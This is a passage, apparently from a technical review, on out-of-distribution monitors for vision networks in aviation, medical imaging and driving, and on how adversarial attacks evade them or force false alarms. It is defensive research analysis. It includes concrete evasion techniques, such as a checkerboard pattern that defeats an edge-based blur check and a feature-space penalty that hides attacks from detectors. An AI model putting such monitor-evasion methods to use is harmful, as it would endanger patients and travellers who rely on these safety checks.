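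These four studies show that physical attacks on perception are possible, but none tested whether an OOD monitor would have raised an alarm. A monitor might detect a sticker more easily than faint pixel changes, because a sticker must be large and bold enough to work from a distance and may therefore look unusual. It is also harder for the attacker to keep the monitor's OOD score low as the view changes than for one stored image. The monitor could still miss the sticker, especially since ordinary graffiti on real signs will push designers towards a more tolerant threshold.

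## Monitors and attacks in aviation

Aircraft developers have to convince a regulator before a system flies. EASA, the European regulator, includes OOD detection in its guidance among the minimum requirements that a developer should write down for a learned component.

### Inputs from outside the domain

EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02 of its guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, distinguishes the operational domain (OD), which covers the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which covers only the learned component. For example, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a German Aerospace Center drone that could fly at up to 100 metres, but whose person-detection network was meant to work only between 20 and 50 metres.

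EASA expects developers to prepare for data from outside the ODD or the OD. The system needs a monitor to detect such data. If the data is outside the ODD, the learned component needs some other way to deliver its intended behaviour. If it is outside the OD, the system can't perform its function, and alerts and procedures have to keep the aircraft safe. A developer may need some or all of these measures.

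Checking an image is much harder than checking an altitude against two limits. For images, EASA suggests that developers could consider an OOD discriminator (another name for an OOD detector), but does not require one. The discriminator would check whether an image is familiar, not whether it is within the ODD. The causes EASA mentions for OOD data are sensor limits, sensor failures and changes in operating conditions, none of which involves an attacker.

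The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them on 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

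In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for a ten-week consultation. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed". There appears to be no final decision on either document, so Issue 02 remains the latest finished guidance.

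### What detection is worth

Aviation engineers grade each possible failure by its effect, from Minor through Major and Hazardous to Catastrophic. Cima and colleagues graded the failures of Daedalean's camera system for spotting other aircraft, considering one version that advises a pilot and another that guides an autonomous aircraft.

| Version | Wrong guidance, detected | Wrong guidance, undetected, with a threat present |
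|---|---|---|
| Advises a pilot | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guides an autonomous aircraft | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

An autonomous aircraft that detects that its guidance is wrong still needs another way to avoid the other aircraft, because it has no pilot who can ignore the guidance and look out of the window.

For large aeroplanes, a Hazardous failure should happen less than about once in $10^7$ flight hours and a Catastrophic one less than once in $10^9$. The reference figure for a Minor failure is about once in $10^3$ hours. Detection therefore loosens the limit by a factor of 10,000 for the pilot's version and 100 for the autonomous one. Limits for small aircraft can be looser.

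Suppose the pilot's version gives wrong guidance with a threat present once in 100,000 hours. To keep the undetected cases within the Hazardous limit, the monitor can miss at most

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-5}} = 1\%$$

of them. Attacks that caused wrong guidance a tenth as often but evaded the monitor 90% of the time would exceed the limit ninefold on their own.

Evasion raises the severity of a failure from Minor to Hazardous when there is a pilot, and from Hazardous to Catastrophic when the aircraft is autonomous, even though the network's output is no worse. A forced alarm makes the system discard good guidance, which should have roughly the same effect as a detected error. An attacker who can only force alarms should therefore cause a roughly Minor failure with a pilot and a Hazardous one without.

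These grades also determine how rigorous the development has to be. Items whose failure could be Catastrophic normally need development assurance level A, and those whose failure could be Hazardous need level B. EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items at level A or B, and it sets equivalent limits for air traffic systems. It cites the lack of operational experience and of accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives.

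The autonomous version exceeds this limit even if the monitor detects every error. For the pilot's version, much depends on how much credit the monitor gets. Conventional practice allows a designer to split a level B function between two independent level C items if both must fail to cause the hazard. A good monitor could therefore bring the network within EASA's limit. EASA doesn't allow developers to lower the level of items inside a learned component, so this option seems to be open only to a monitor outside it.

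EASA also warns developers who rely on independent items to check that the items' errors are uncorrelated. A test with fog and camera noise might show this convincingly, but it would provide little evidence on whether the split to level C is justified under an adaptive attack.

### Is the monitor easier to assure than the network?

Giving the network a lower assurance level shifts part of the assurance burden to the monitor. Cima and colleagues object that the monitor may be just as hard to assure as the function it monitors.

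When a traffic detector reports no aircraft ahead, a monitor can tell whether the report is wrong only by finding out whether an aircraft is there, which is the original problem. If a simple, reliable way to do this existed, the designer could use it instead of the neural network. An OOD monitor avoids this problem by measuring how closely the image resembles the network's training data. But if the monitor is an autoencoder, it is a second neural network with its own training data and errors. If it only measures brightness, engineers can easily verify the code but will struggle to show that brightness predicts the detector's mistakes.

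Supporters of runtime assurance reply that a monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is about to leave a safe region, which can be much simpler than checking whether the network is right. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, is based on this idea. A complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft while a safety monitor checks its outputs. If the outputs cross a preset threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function. The complex function may be impossible to assure before flight, so the safety argument relies on the monitor, switch and recovery function, which engineers can keep simple enough to assure by conventional methods.

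Cofer and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to an aircraft that taxis itself. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to follow the centreline, and other monitors use position sensors, inertial sensors and computer vision to detect large deviations from it. An autoencoder also flags unfamiliar images, but Cofer and colleagues don't treat it as a trusted component, so the main safety argument should hold even if the autoencoder never raises an alarm.

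This arrangement limits what an attacker gains by evading the OOD monitor. If someone paints a false centreline that misleads the network but looks familiar to the autoencoder, the aircraft starts to drift, its position sensors register the drift, and the recovery function takes over. The attacker would also have to deceive the position sensors or cause harm without a large deviation, for example by hiding an obstacle on the centreline. If the autoencoder's alarm can also trigger the recovery function, an attacker could still activate it by forcing an alarm.

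The design is only as reliable as its independent measurements. Torens and colleagues note that Cofer and colleagues give few details about how they check the vision-based monitor's video. If that monitor and the network use the same camera, the painted line might fool both.

The reply to Cima and colleagues is convincing for taxiing, because an aircraft can measure its position without the network. It is much weaker for spotting a glider without a transponder or a person on a landing pad. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Cima and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for the tasks where designers are most likely to fall back on an OOD monitor.

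According to Torens and colleagues, the ASTM practice gives only generic advice on thresholds and has no requirements for when or how to switch. They consider it a "major gap" that the practice doesn't explain how the architecture fits with development assurance levels. They also found that most applications of the practice check a controller's outputs, with little discussion of protecting a network from bad inputs.

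### A monitor tested in flight

Torens and colleagues tried to fill this last gap using a drone in place of an air taxi, which must check that nobody is on the landing pad before it lands. A neural network detected people in the camera images while two monitors ran alongside it. One checked the drone's altitude, speed, camera angle and position against the ODD. The other measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image. The system accepted the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor flagged a problem.

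The team made 12 flights at an airport in Cochstedt, Germany, in October 2022, using mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. They hand-labelled 587 randomly selected images, which contained 684 objects.

| Images | Precision (share of reported people who were there) | Recall (share of people there whom the network reported) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD | 96% | 87% |

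These very simple checks produced a large improvement, but its size depends partly on the test. Six of the twelve flights were designed to break at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, where this monitor is not meant to raise an alarm.

For the final flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the image. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure fell from at least 0.1 without the tape to at most 0.01 with it. Any threshold between those two values would have separated the blurred images from the others perfectly.

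The test included no adversarial inputs, and this tenfold gap would be easy to close on purpose. The edge measure is the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a Laplace filter. One common version of this filter adds a pixel's four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. On smooth concrete, a checkerboard pattern that alternately adds and subtracts four brightness steps gives

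$$4 \times (-4) - 4 \times 4 = -32$$

at the brighter pixels and +32 at the darker ones. Even if the software counts only the positive values, half the pixels in the pattern become "edges". An attacker who can alter the image after it leaves the camera could use this faint pattern to pass off a blurred image as a sharp one. Other versions of the filter would need a different pattern, but they are no harder to analyse.

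The ODD monitor is harder to fool with a picture because it doesn't use the camera. Nothing printed on the landing pad will change the drone's measured altitude. For the same reason, the monitor can't detect an altered image that arrives while the drone is flying normally. It depends on satellite navigation for the drone's position and altitude, and subtracts the terrain height from that altitude. A false navigation signal could therefore prevent an alarm when the drone is at the wrong height or trigger one when it is at the right height.

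Forced alarms matter more for an air taxi than for a car, because an air taxi can't just stop. If the network falsely reports a person, the aircraft can hover and look again, ask a pilot for help or fly to another pad. Torens and colleagues, crediting their reviewers, note that an attacker could cause a high rate of these errors, or cause them in several places at once. This would be a denial-of-service attack, and the aircraft might run out of safe alternatives. An attacker who forces the image monitor's alarm could have a similar effect, since the proposed response is to disable automatic landing and hand control to a human pilot.

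During the flights, the monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot and displayed its results to an operator on a video stream. The flights therefore provide evidence about detecting unsuitable conditions, but not about whether switching to a fallback is safe.

### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors one after another on a network that finds the runway during landing. The first used the aircraft's position and attitude to check the ODD. The second measured the same four image properties as the German drone. The third was a range monitor built from the network's logits for runways it had found correctly.

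The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the bounding box too inaccurately. Without a monitor, the network got 20.2% of the images wrong. The first two columns of results below are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Errors as a share of rejections |
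|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Range | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, and Dario and colleagues rightly point out that the monitors mostly catch different errors. However, the monitors also reject 41% of the images. Among the images they accept, the network is still wrong 17.7% of the time, only slightly less often than the 20.2% without monitors.

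The last column shows why. If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected images would be ones the network got wrong, and the image-property monitor's figure was only 21%. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is right to reject an image from outside the ODD even if the network finds the runway. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

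They then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. With the strongest noise, the network got 81.6% of images wrong. The image-property monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting every image, while the range monitor caught only 6% of them. This supports using a separate monitor on the input, at least for gross faults.

The result for medium frosted blur is more worrying. The blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but left the image-property monitor's four numbers mostly within their normal ranges. The monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, compared with 19.1% of the ordinary ones, and caught less than a sixth of the errors.

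An attacker would try to cause the same effect deliberately, perhaps by changing only the few pixels that show a distant runway. Dario and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs. Their scheme relies on monitors that read the network's activations or outputs, in this case the range monitor, to detect attacks on familiar images. But the range monitor examines the logits behind each runway the network reports, so an attack that makes the runway disappear may leave it with nothing to check.

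### What EASA asks about attacks

EASA addresses attackers in the information security part of Issue 02, separately from its advice on data outside the ODD. That part builds on existing aviation rules, which cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on the ground or on board. Someone who paints a false line on a taxiway doesn't interact with any electronics, so a narrow reading of that phrase would leave out some of the simplest attacks on a camera.

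The objectives for machine learning are broader. A developer should identify security risks that affect safety, document how to reduce them, and verify that the protections work. EASA suggests considering three kinds of attack:

- Evasion, in which small changes to an input cause a large change in the output.
- Poisoning, in which the attacker alters data to change what the model learns.
- Oracle attacks, in which the attacker submits carefully chosen inputs and observes the outputs to learn how the model works.

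"Evasion" here means fooling the learned model, not getting past its monitor. A developer could therefore run PGD against a runway detector, show that the detector resists the attack, and reasonably claim to have covered evasion without attacking the monitor. The objectives should also apply to an autoencoder monitor, because it is a learned model. It is less clear that they apply to a monitor that checks four image properties, even though an attacker would find that monitor easier to analyse. None of the objectives specifically requires an attack on the network and the monitor together.

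Oracle attacks are relevant to monitors because an alarm is also an output. Torens and colleagues propose a warning light and a count of recently rejected images, which would help a pilot decide whether to abort a flight. Anyone who could see this display during a test flight could learn roughly where the monitor's thresholds are.

EASA notes that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a machine learning system may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants these systems to fail "safely and securely" under new and unforeseen attacks. A system that becomes safe only after its OOD monitor raises an alarm doesn't meet that aim, because the monitor may miss a new attack. The taxiing aircraft comes closer to meeting it, because its position sensors can trigger the recovery function without an alarm from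 the autoencoder.

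## Monitors and attacks in medical imaging

Medical images usually reach a network as stored files. A scanner sends its images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which forwards them to a network that might outline a tumour or mark a scan as urgent. An OOD monitor withholds the network's result if the image shows the wrong body part, is badly blurred, comes from an unfamiliar scanner or shows a disease missing from the training data. A clinician then usually reads the image without the network's help.

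### What clinical monitors catch

A network that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia" will also give one of those answers for an X-ray of a knee. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) built a monitor to catch such errors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*. Most of them work at the FDA, the US medical device regulator, but the paper is research, not FDA policy. The monitor reduces each image to a list of features, measures their distance from the training average, and raises an alarm if that distance is more than three standard deviations from its usual value.

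The table gives results for two tasks. The last column follows from the other two because the overall error rate must lie between the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

| Images that should raise an alarm | Overall accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT images that aren't horizontal cross-sections | 91.3% | 2.0% | at least 8.7% |
| Anything other than a chest X-ray | 99.5% | 1.6% | at most about 0.5% |

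If a hospital sent the network 500 acceptable CT images a day, the first monitor would reject more than 40 of them. Simple image statistics such as the mean and standard deviation could not separate chest X-rays from other medical images, so the monitor needed features from a trained network.

Zamzmi and colleagues also monitored the stream of images. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, they detected within two days that the share of unfamiliar images had risen from 0–1% to 3–5%. This would help detect a new scanner or a misdirected feed, but one altered scan a month would barely change the share.

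Telling diseases apart in the same body part is harder. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) presents a monitor for a network that outlines lung tumours. The monitor uses the network's activations only from the regions around each supposed tumour to determine whether the scan belongs to a lung cancer patient. Training it takes as few as 20 suitable and 20 unsuitable scans. Its AUROC was above 93% for scans of other chest conditions, such as blood clots in the lung, and above 99% for scans of kidney cancer and healthy abdomens.

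If the network finds no tumour, this monitor gives the scan the highest possible score and flags it for review. An attacker who hides a patient's only tumour would therefore trigger an alarm. To avoid this, the attacker could make the network outline a false tumour elsewhere, but would then have to make the activations around it look ordinary.

Some published tests are too small to support a safety claim. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy and a 2% false alarm rate on 50 brain scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. The monitor therefore raised one false alarm and missed none of the 50 other images, which shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 5.8%. The paper describes the test as limited and lists adding harder cases, such as damaged MRI images, as future work.

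### Who would alter a scan

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) mentions that patients might alter their own results to defraud an insurer, and that saboteurs might try to cause a misdiagnosis.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, focus on billing. If an insurer pays for a procedure only when an algorithm confirms the diagnosis from an image, a clinic that earns money from the procedure has a reason to alter that image. They point out that some providers already choose billing codes to get claims approved, so altering an image would extend an existing practice.

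In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed how an outsider might tamper with CT scans, using a generative network to add or remove lung cancer. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans where it had been added, and judged 94% of the patients whose cancer had been removed from the scans to be healthy. After they were told about the attack and given new scans, they still misdiagnosed 60% of those with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. The researchers also intercepted scans inside a hospital, with its permission, by connecting a small device to its network.

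This attack alters the tissue shown in the image. The result looks real to an expert, so an OOD monitor may well classify it as in-distribution.

A digital signature is a much better defence than an OOD score against tampering in storage or transit. If the scanner signs each image and the network's software checks the signature, changing even one pixel makes the check fail. Signatures don't help when the attacker controls the scanner or takes the picture, as a dishonest clinic would.

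There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone altering a patient's scan to fool a diagnostic network. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because faint changes are invisible and a hospital that doesn't check its files for tampering would be unlikely to find them.

### Why the first attacks were easy to detect

Ma and colleagues attacked three classifiers for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal (fundus) photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. The classifiers were right on 91%, 94% and 88% of ordinary images, respectively. When PGD changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, accuracy fell below 0.5% for all three.

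The researchers then trained detectors on the classifiers' activations for ordinary and attacked images. The best known of these used kernel density, which measures how closely training images of the same class surround an image. Its AUROC against each of four attacks was at least 99.3% on all three kinds of image, and 100% on fundus images. A detector of another type, trained only on FGSM attacks, recognised the other three perfectly. On everyday photographs, such detectors often scored below 80% against some attacks.

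A short calculation helps explain why these attacks are so conspicuous. Suppose a network chooses between two diagnoses and the attacker wants the false one, which currently has probability $p_1$. Let $z_i$ be an activation in the last hidden layer, with weight $w_{i0}$ towards the true diagnosis and $w_{i1}$ towards the false one. The gradient of the attacker's loss is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0}-w_{i1}).$$

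The first factor is always positive and the weights are fixed, so the gradient never changes sign. Each step of the attack therefore tends to push the activations in the same direction. Attacks such as PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so their steps don't shrink as the false diagnosis becomes more certain. The activations can end up far from those of any ordinary image.

The near-perfect results belong in cell A because the attacks targeted only the classifier. The detectors were also trained on attacked images. Ma and colleagues warned that later attacks might produce activations indistinguishable from normal ones.

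### Hiding the attack among ordinary images

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, built such an attack. The attacker first records the classifier's activations for ordinary images with the false diagnosis and groups them into clusters. The attack then adds this penalty to its usual loss:

$$\sum_l \frac{\lambda_l}{2}\,(h_l(x)-\mu_l)^\top \Sigma_l^{-1}(h_l(x)-\mu_l).$$

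Here $h_l(x)$ is the vector of activations in layer $l$, $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ are the centre and covariance of the best-matching cluster, and $\lambda_l$ is that layer's weight. The penalty is a Mahalanobis score summed over all layers, so reducing it makes the altered image look ordinary throughout the network.

The table shows the effect on four detectors, using 3,663 fundus images and 5,863 chest X-rays from public collections. Each cell gives the result for a standard attack, then for the same attack with the penalty. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than 1/256. Miss rates are for a 10% false alarm rate.

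| Detector | Fundus AUROC | Fundus miss rate | Chest X-ray AUROC | Chest X-ray miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0% → 74.2% | 3% → 80% | 100% → 73.1% | 0% → 93% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.6% → 6.4% | 0.5% → 100% | 100% → 0.0% | 0% → 100% |
| Local dimensionality (based on distances to neighbouring images) | 99.8% → 78.3% | 0% → 59% | 100% → 48.6% | 0% → 98% |
| Neural network trained on attacked images | 100% → 60.0% | 0% → 87% | 100% → 31.8% | 0% → 99% |

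The attacker in these tests knew the classifier's weights but nothing about the detector, so keeping the detector secret wouldn't have helped. The attack also worked, though less reliably, when the attacker knew only the classifier's design and trained a substitute. With perturbations of fundus images limited to 4/256, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 100% to 9.1%, while the share of images that got the false diagnosis fell from 83.2% to 68.2%.

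A narrower adaptive attack, which targeted only the kernel density detector, cut that detector's AUROC on fundus images to 51.6%, but the local dimensionality detector still scored 90.9% and the trained network 95.0%. From this result alone, a hospital using all three might have wrongly concluded that if an attack evaded one detector, the others would catch it.

*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to 1,486 three-dimensional CT scans of brain bleeds. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 100% to 0.0% with each of four underlying attacks.

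In the 2020 study, changes of at most 1/256 could raise the average activation in a late layer from 0.375 to 2.048 for fundus images, compared with a rise from 0.190 to 0.264 for CIFAR-10 photographs. These large shifts made the early attacks easy to catch, but they also make later attacks easy to hide, because an attacker who can move activations that far out of the ordinary range can also steer them back into it.

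### A partial recovery

Yao, He and Zhou (2021) tried to limit that control in *Medical Aegis*. Their defence first compresses each image as a JPEG, which removes some of the fine detail that attacks rely on. It then runs a detector that uses both early and late layers. Attacks with a limit of 4/256 raised the average activation by 481% in the last hidden layer, but by only 7% in the first measured layer. The researchers trained the detector on images that an attacker kept adjusting to evade it.

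Compression alone only partly helped the older detectors. It raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 0.7% to 75.1% against the camouflaged attack on fundus images, now with a limit of 16/256. At a 10% false alarm rate, the detector still missed 84% of the attacks.

The complete defence did much better, with an AUROC of 98.7% to 100% against several adaptive attacks, including one with full knowledge of the detector. The detector without compression scored 90.2% to 92.7% against the attacks with full knowledge. A version that used only a late layer scored 41.9% against one of them. This fits Gasimov's finding on traffic signs that attacks are harder to detect in late layers.

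These results are encouraging, but they come from the developers' own tests. The attack with full knowledge added its two goals using a fixed weight, and the TriScore study showed how much a poorly chosen weight can weaken an attack. The complete defence also had an AUROC of only 92.3% against one conventional attack on fundus images, compared with 97.7% for the detector without compression. Yao and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to the adaptive attacks. If so, a different adaptive attack might do better than the ones they tried.

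### Attacks on detectors of unfamiliar scans

All these attacks start from an ordinary image of the right kind. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) also tested attacks that start from unfamiliar images. Each detector was trained on one class of image and had to flag the others. The attack changed each pixel value by up to 2/255 to make unfamiliar images look familiar to the detector, and vice versa. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack.

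| Detector | Head CT | Brain MRI | Covid-19 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 98.5% → 1.3% | 91.4% → 0.0% | 77.7% → 3.8% |
| Transformaly | 78.1% → 5.8% | 98.3% → 4.5% | 91.0% → 9.1% |
| RODEO (trained to resist attacks) | 87.3% → 68.6% | 76.3% → 68.4% | 79.6% → 58.3% |

PatchCore was the best of the nine detectors on unaltered head CT scans but was almost useless after the attack. RODEO kept some of its ability to tell the images apart under attack, but its result on unaltered brain MRI scans was the lowest in the table. A hospital that expects misfiled scans every day but almost never expects an attack might reasonably prefer Transformaly for brain MRI, as long as the hospital doesn't claim that the detector protects against attackers.

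*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for its radiology detector, which disturbs an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. The paper reports unusually high detection rates and claims "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" against the method. That is hard to believe without a proof, because an attacker could include the disturbances in the search for an adversarial image, as with VisionGuard's compression step.

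### When a clinician would notice

Ma and colleagues argue that faint attacks have little effect when medical experts are involved. This is plausible if the expert reads the image independently. A radiologist can't see a change of 1/255 but can still see the tumour, so the diagnosis should be right even though nobody discovers the tampering. Clinician review protects much less against an attack like the one in *CT-GAN*, which removes the tumour from the image.

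Review also helps less if the clinician sees the network's answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly. When a monitor raises an alarm, the clinician should therefore review the image without seeing the network's answer.

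If a hospital relied on the kernel density detector above and rechecked only flagged fundus images, about eight in ten camouflaged attacks would escape review. Some systems, such as IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to screen for diabetic eye disease, have no routine review because they don't need a clinician to interpret the image. A patient with a false negative might not be tested again for a year.

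A forced alarm is usually less harmful in a hospital than on a motorway, because the scan goes to a person. It can still cause a dangerous delay. If a network normally moves suspected brain bleeds to the top of the reading list, an alarm that cancels its result could leave an urgent scan in the ordinary queue. An attacker who forced many alarms at once could also overload the clinicians who review the flagged scans.

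### What device rules ask

The FDA addressed distribution shift and attacks in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency warns that performance may change as patients, equipment or clinical practice change, and encourages developers to plan how to monitor it. The draft's cybersecurity section lists "model evasion", where someone crafts or modifies inputs to cause wrong classifications. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a US law in force since 2023 requires makers of connected devices to provide reasonable assurance that those devices are secure.

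The EU's Medical Device Regulation is more general. It requires reliable performance, software development that accounts for information security, protection against unauthorised access, and surveillance after a device goes on sale. These duties can cover a new scanner or a tampered file, but the regulation does not name distribution shift or adversarial inputs. The EU AI Act's robustness article does cover inputs designed to cause mistakes.

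Like EASA's objectives, neither the FDA draft nor the Medical Device Regulation specifically asks for an attack on the network and its monitor together.

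## Monitors designed to withstand attack

Researchers built most of the monitors above for natural shifts and attacked them afterwards. Fewer designs account for attackers from the start. Some only lower the attacker's success rate in tests. Others come with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including adaptive ones, though the limit is often very small.

### Training on attacked inputs

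The most direct defence is to train the network on attacked versions of its training images. Li, Chang and Chen (2025) did this in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, using a network that turns each image into a list of features. Their monitor score is the distance from those features to the features of one of the nearest training images, so an image unlike any in the training set scores high.

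The SaGD method alters the training images with an attack called Jitter, which adds random noise to the network's output while searching for each alteration. Training on attacked images often leaves the network in a state where a small change to its weights greatly increases its errors. To avoid this, each training step first finds the small weight change that would increase errors the most, then corrects the weights as if that change had happened.

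The table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other datasets as the unfamiliar data. The PGD attack took ten steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 21.6% | 82.5% |
| Attacked images | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| Attacked images with the weight correction (SaGD) | 22.5% | 28.7% |

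Training on attacked images accounts for nearly all of the gain. On its own, it made the monitor worse on unaltered images, but the weight correction reversed most of that decline. Almost all of the extra computation happens during training, because each step has to create the attacked images and calculate the gradient twice. Li and colleagues give no timings.

The choice of training attack matters a great deal. When PGD replaced Jitter, the monitor missed 86.6% of unfamiliar images that nobody had altered.

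SaGD also did well against APGD, with a miss rate of 29.1% after 1,000 steps. The paper calls such attacks adaptive, but the term refers to APGD's step size, and the paper describes no attack on the monitor's score. Two results suggest that the attacks targeted only the classifier. Single-step FGSM caused more misses (37.2%) than ten steps of PGD. And with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, PGD lowered the miss rate from 50.9% to 48.3%, which is hard to explain if the attack was designed to evade the monitor.

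Results for ATOM suggest the same thing. Its AUROC under PGD was 72.6% in this study, much higher than under the HALO study's attacks on the monitor itself. Those tests used the same pixel limit but a harder set of unfamiliar images.

A safety argument could therefore include the claim that, at a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor missed 29% of unfamiliar images from six public datasets after a ten-step PGD attack of up to 8/255 that did not target its score. Even this claim needs qualifying, because a car has to use one threshold throughout. The attacks also altered familiar images, so the threshold that gives 5% false alarms is different for each attack.

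### Smoothing the score with noise

An attack depends on a precise pattern of small changes, which random noise can disrupt. Randomised smoothing adds noise to several copies of an image and combines their scores. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that uses 25 noisy copies and takes the median score, which a few extreme values hardly affect. ROSS works with an already trained network and any of several existing scores.

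ROSS also measures how much the 25 scores vary, because the scores of unfamiliar images tend to vary more. Let $b$ be the median score, $d$ the typical distance of the scores from that median, and $t_{95}$ the value that 95% of familiar images stay below. With higher scores meaning less familiar, the final score is

$$s(x)=\max(t_{95},b)-\max(0,\,t_{95}-b)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Suppose $t_{95}=5$ and $\lambda=0.05$. An image with a median of 4 gets a final score of 3 if its scores are stable ($d=0.05$) and 3.9 if they vary more ($d=0.5$). An image with a median of 6 keeps its score of 6 either way.

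The bonus makes no difference to a monitor whose threshold is exactly $t_{95}$, because an image with a median below 5 still scores below 5 after the bonus, and an image with a median above 5 doesn't get one. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median alone and the full score had nearly the same miss rate on CIFAR-100 (69.45% and 69.48%). On CIFAR-10 the full score's miss rate was eight points lower, probably because the threshold in the test differed slightly from $t_{95}$.

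Smoothing protects about equally well against forced alarms and evasion. Stoica and colleagues applied it to GEN, a score based on how evenly the network spreads its probability across classes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and changes of up to 8/255, GEN's AUROC was 26.0% under forced alarms and 3.5% under evasion. With ROSS, the figures were 56.9% and 54.3%, which are large improvements but still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

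More noise gives more protection only up to a point, and makes the monitor worse when there is no attack. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate, followed by AUROCs.

| Noise level | No attack | Evasion, 4/255 | Evasion, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32%, 91% | 85%, 56% | 96%, 19% |
| 0.05 | 36%, 90% | 71%, 67% | 85%, 44% |
| 0.1 | 46%, 85% | 70%, 72% | 88%, 54% |
| 0.25 | 82%, 59% | 84%, 57% | 84%, 50% |

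Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1 and describe the loss on unaltered images as minimal. But at a fixed false alarm rate, the monitor misses 46% of unaltered unfamiliar images at 0.1, compared with 32% at the lowest level.

The method took 11.4 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, only slightly longer than the 9.6 milliseconds for a plain softmax score, because the card processed all 25 copies at once. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. A 512 by 512 image has 256 times as many pixels, so processing 25 copies would probably slow down a car's computer much more.

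The main attacks targeted the underlying score, without the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test on ROSS, with five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255, in which the attacker averaged gradients over random noise. This attack did less damage than the ordinary one, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They say this is to be expected because averaging over noise gives the attacker a less precise gradient. But the adaptive attack may instead have been badly tuned, as one was in the TriScore tests.

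The results support a claim such as "At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor missed 70% of unfamiliar test images after a 40-step attack on its underlying score with perturbations of up to 4/255," but few safety arguments would benefit from that claim.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate replaces test results with a proof. Suppose an unfamiliar image $x$ scores $m$ above the threshold, and the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the image. The size of a change $\delta$ is its Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Then

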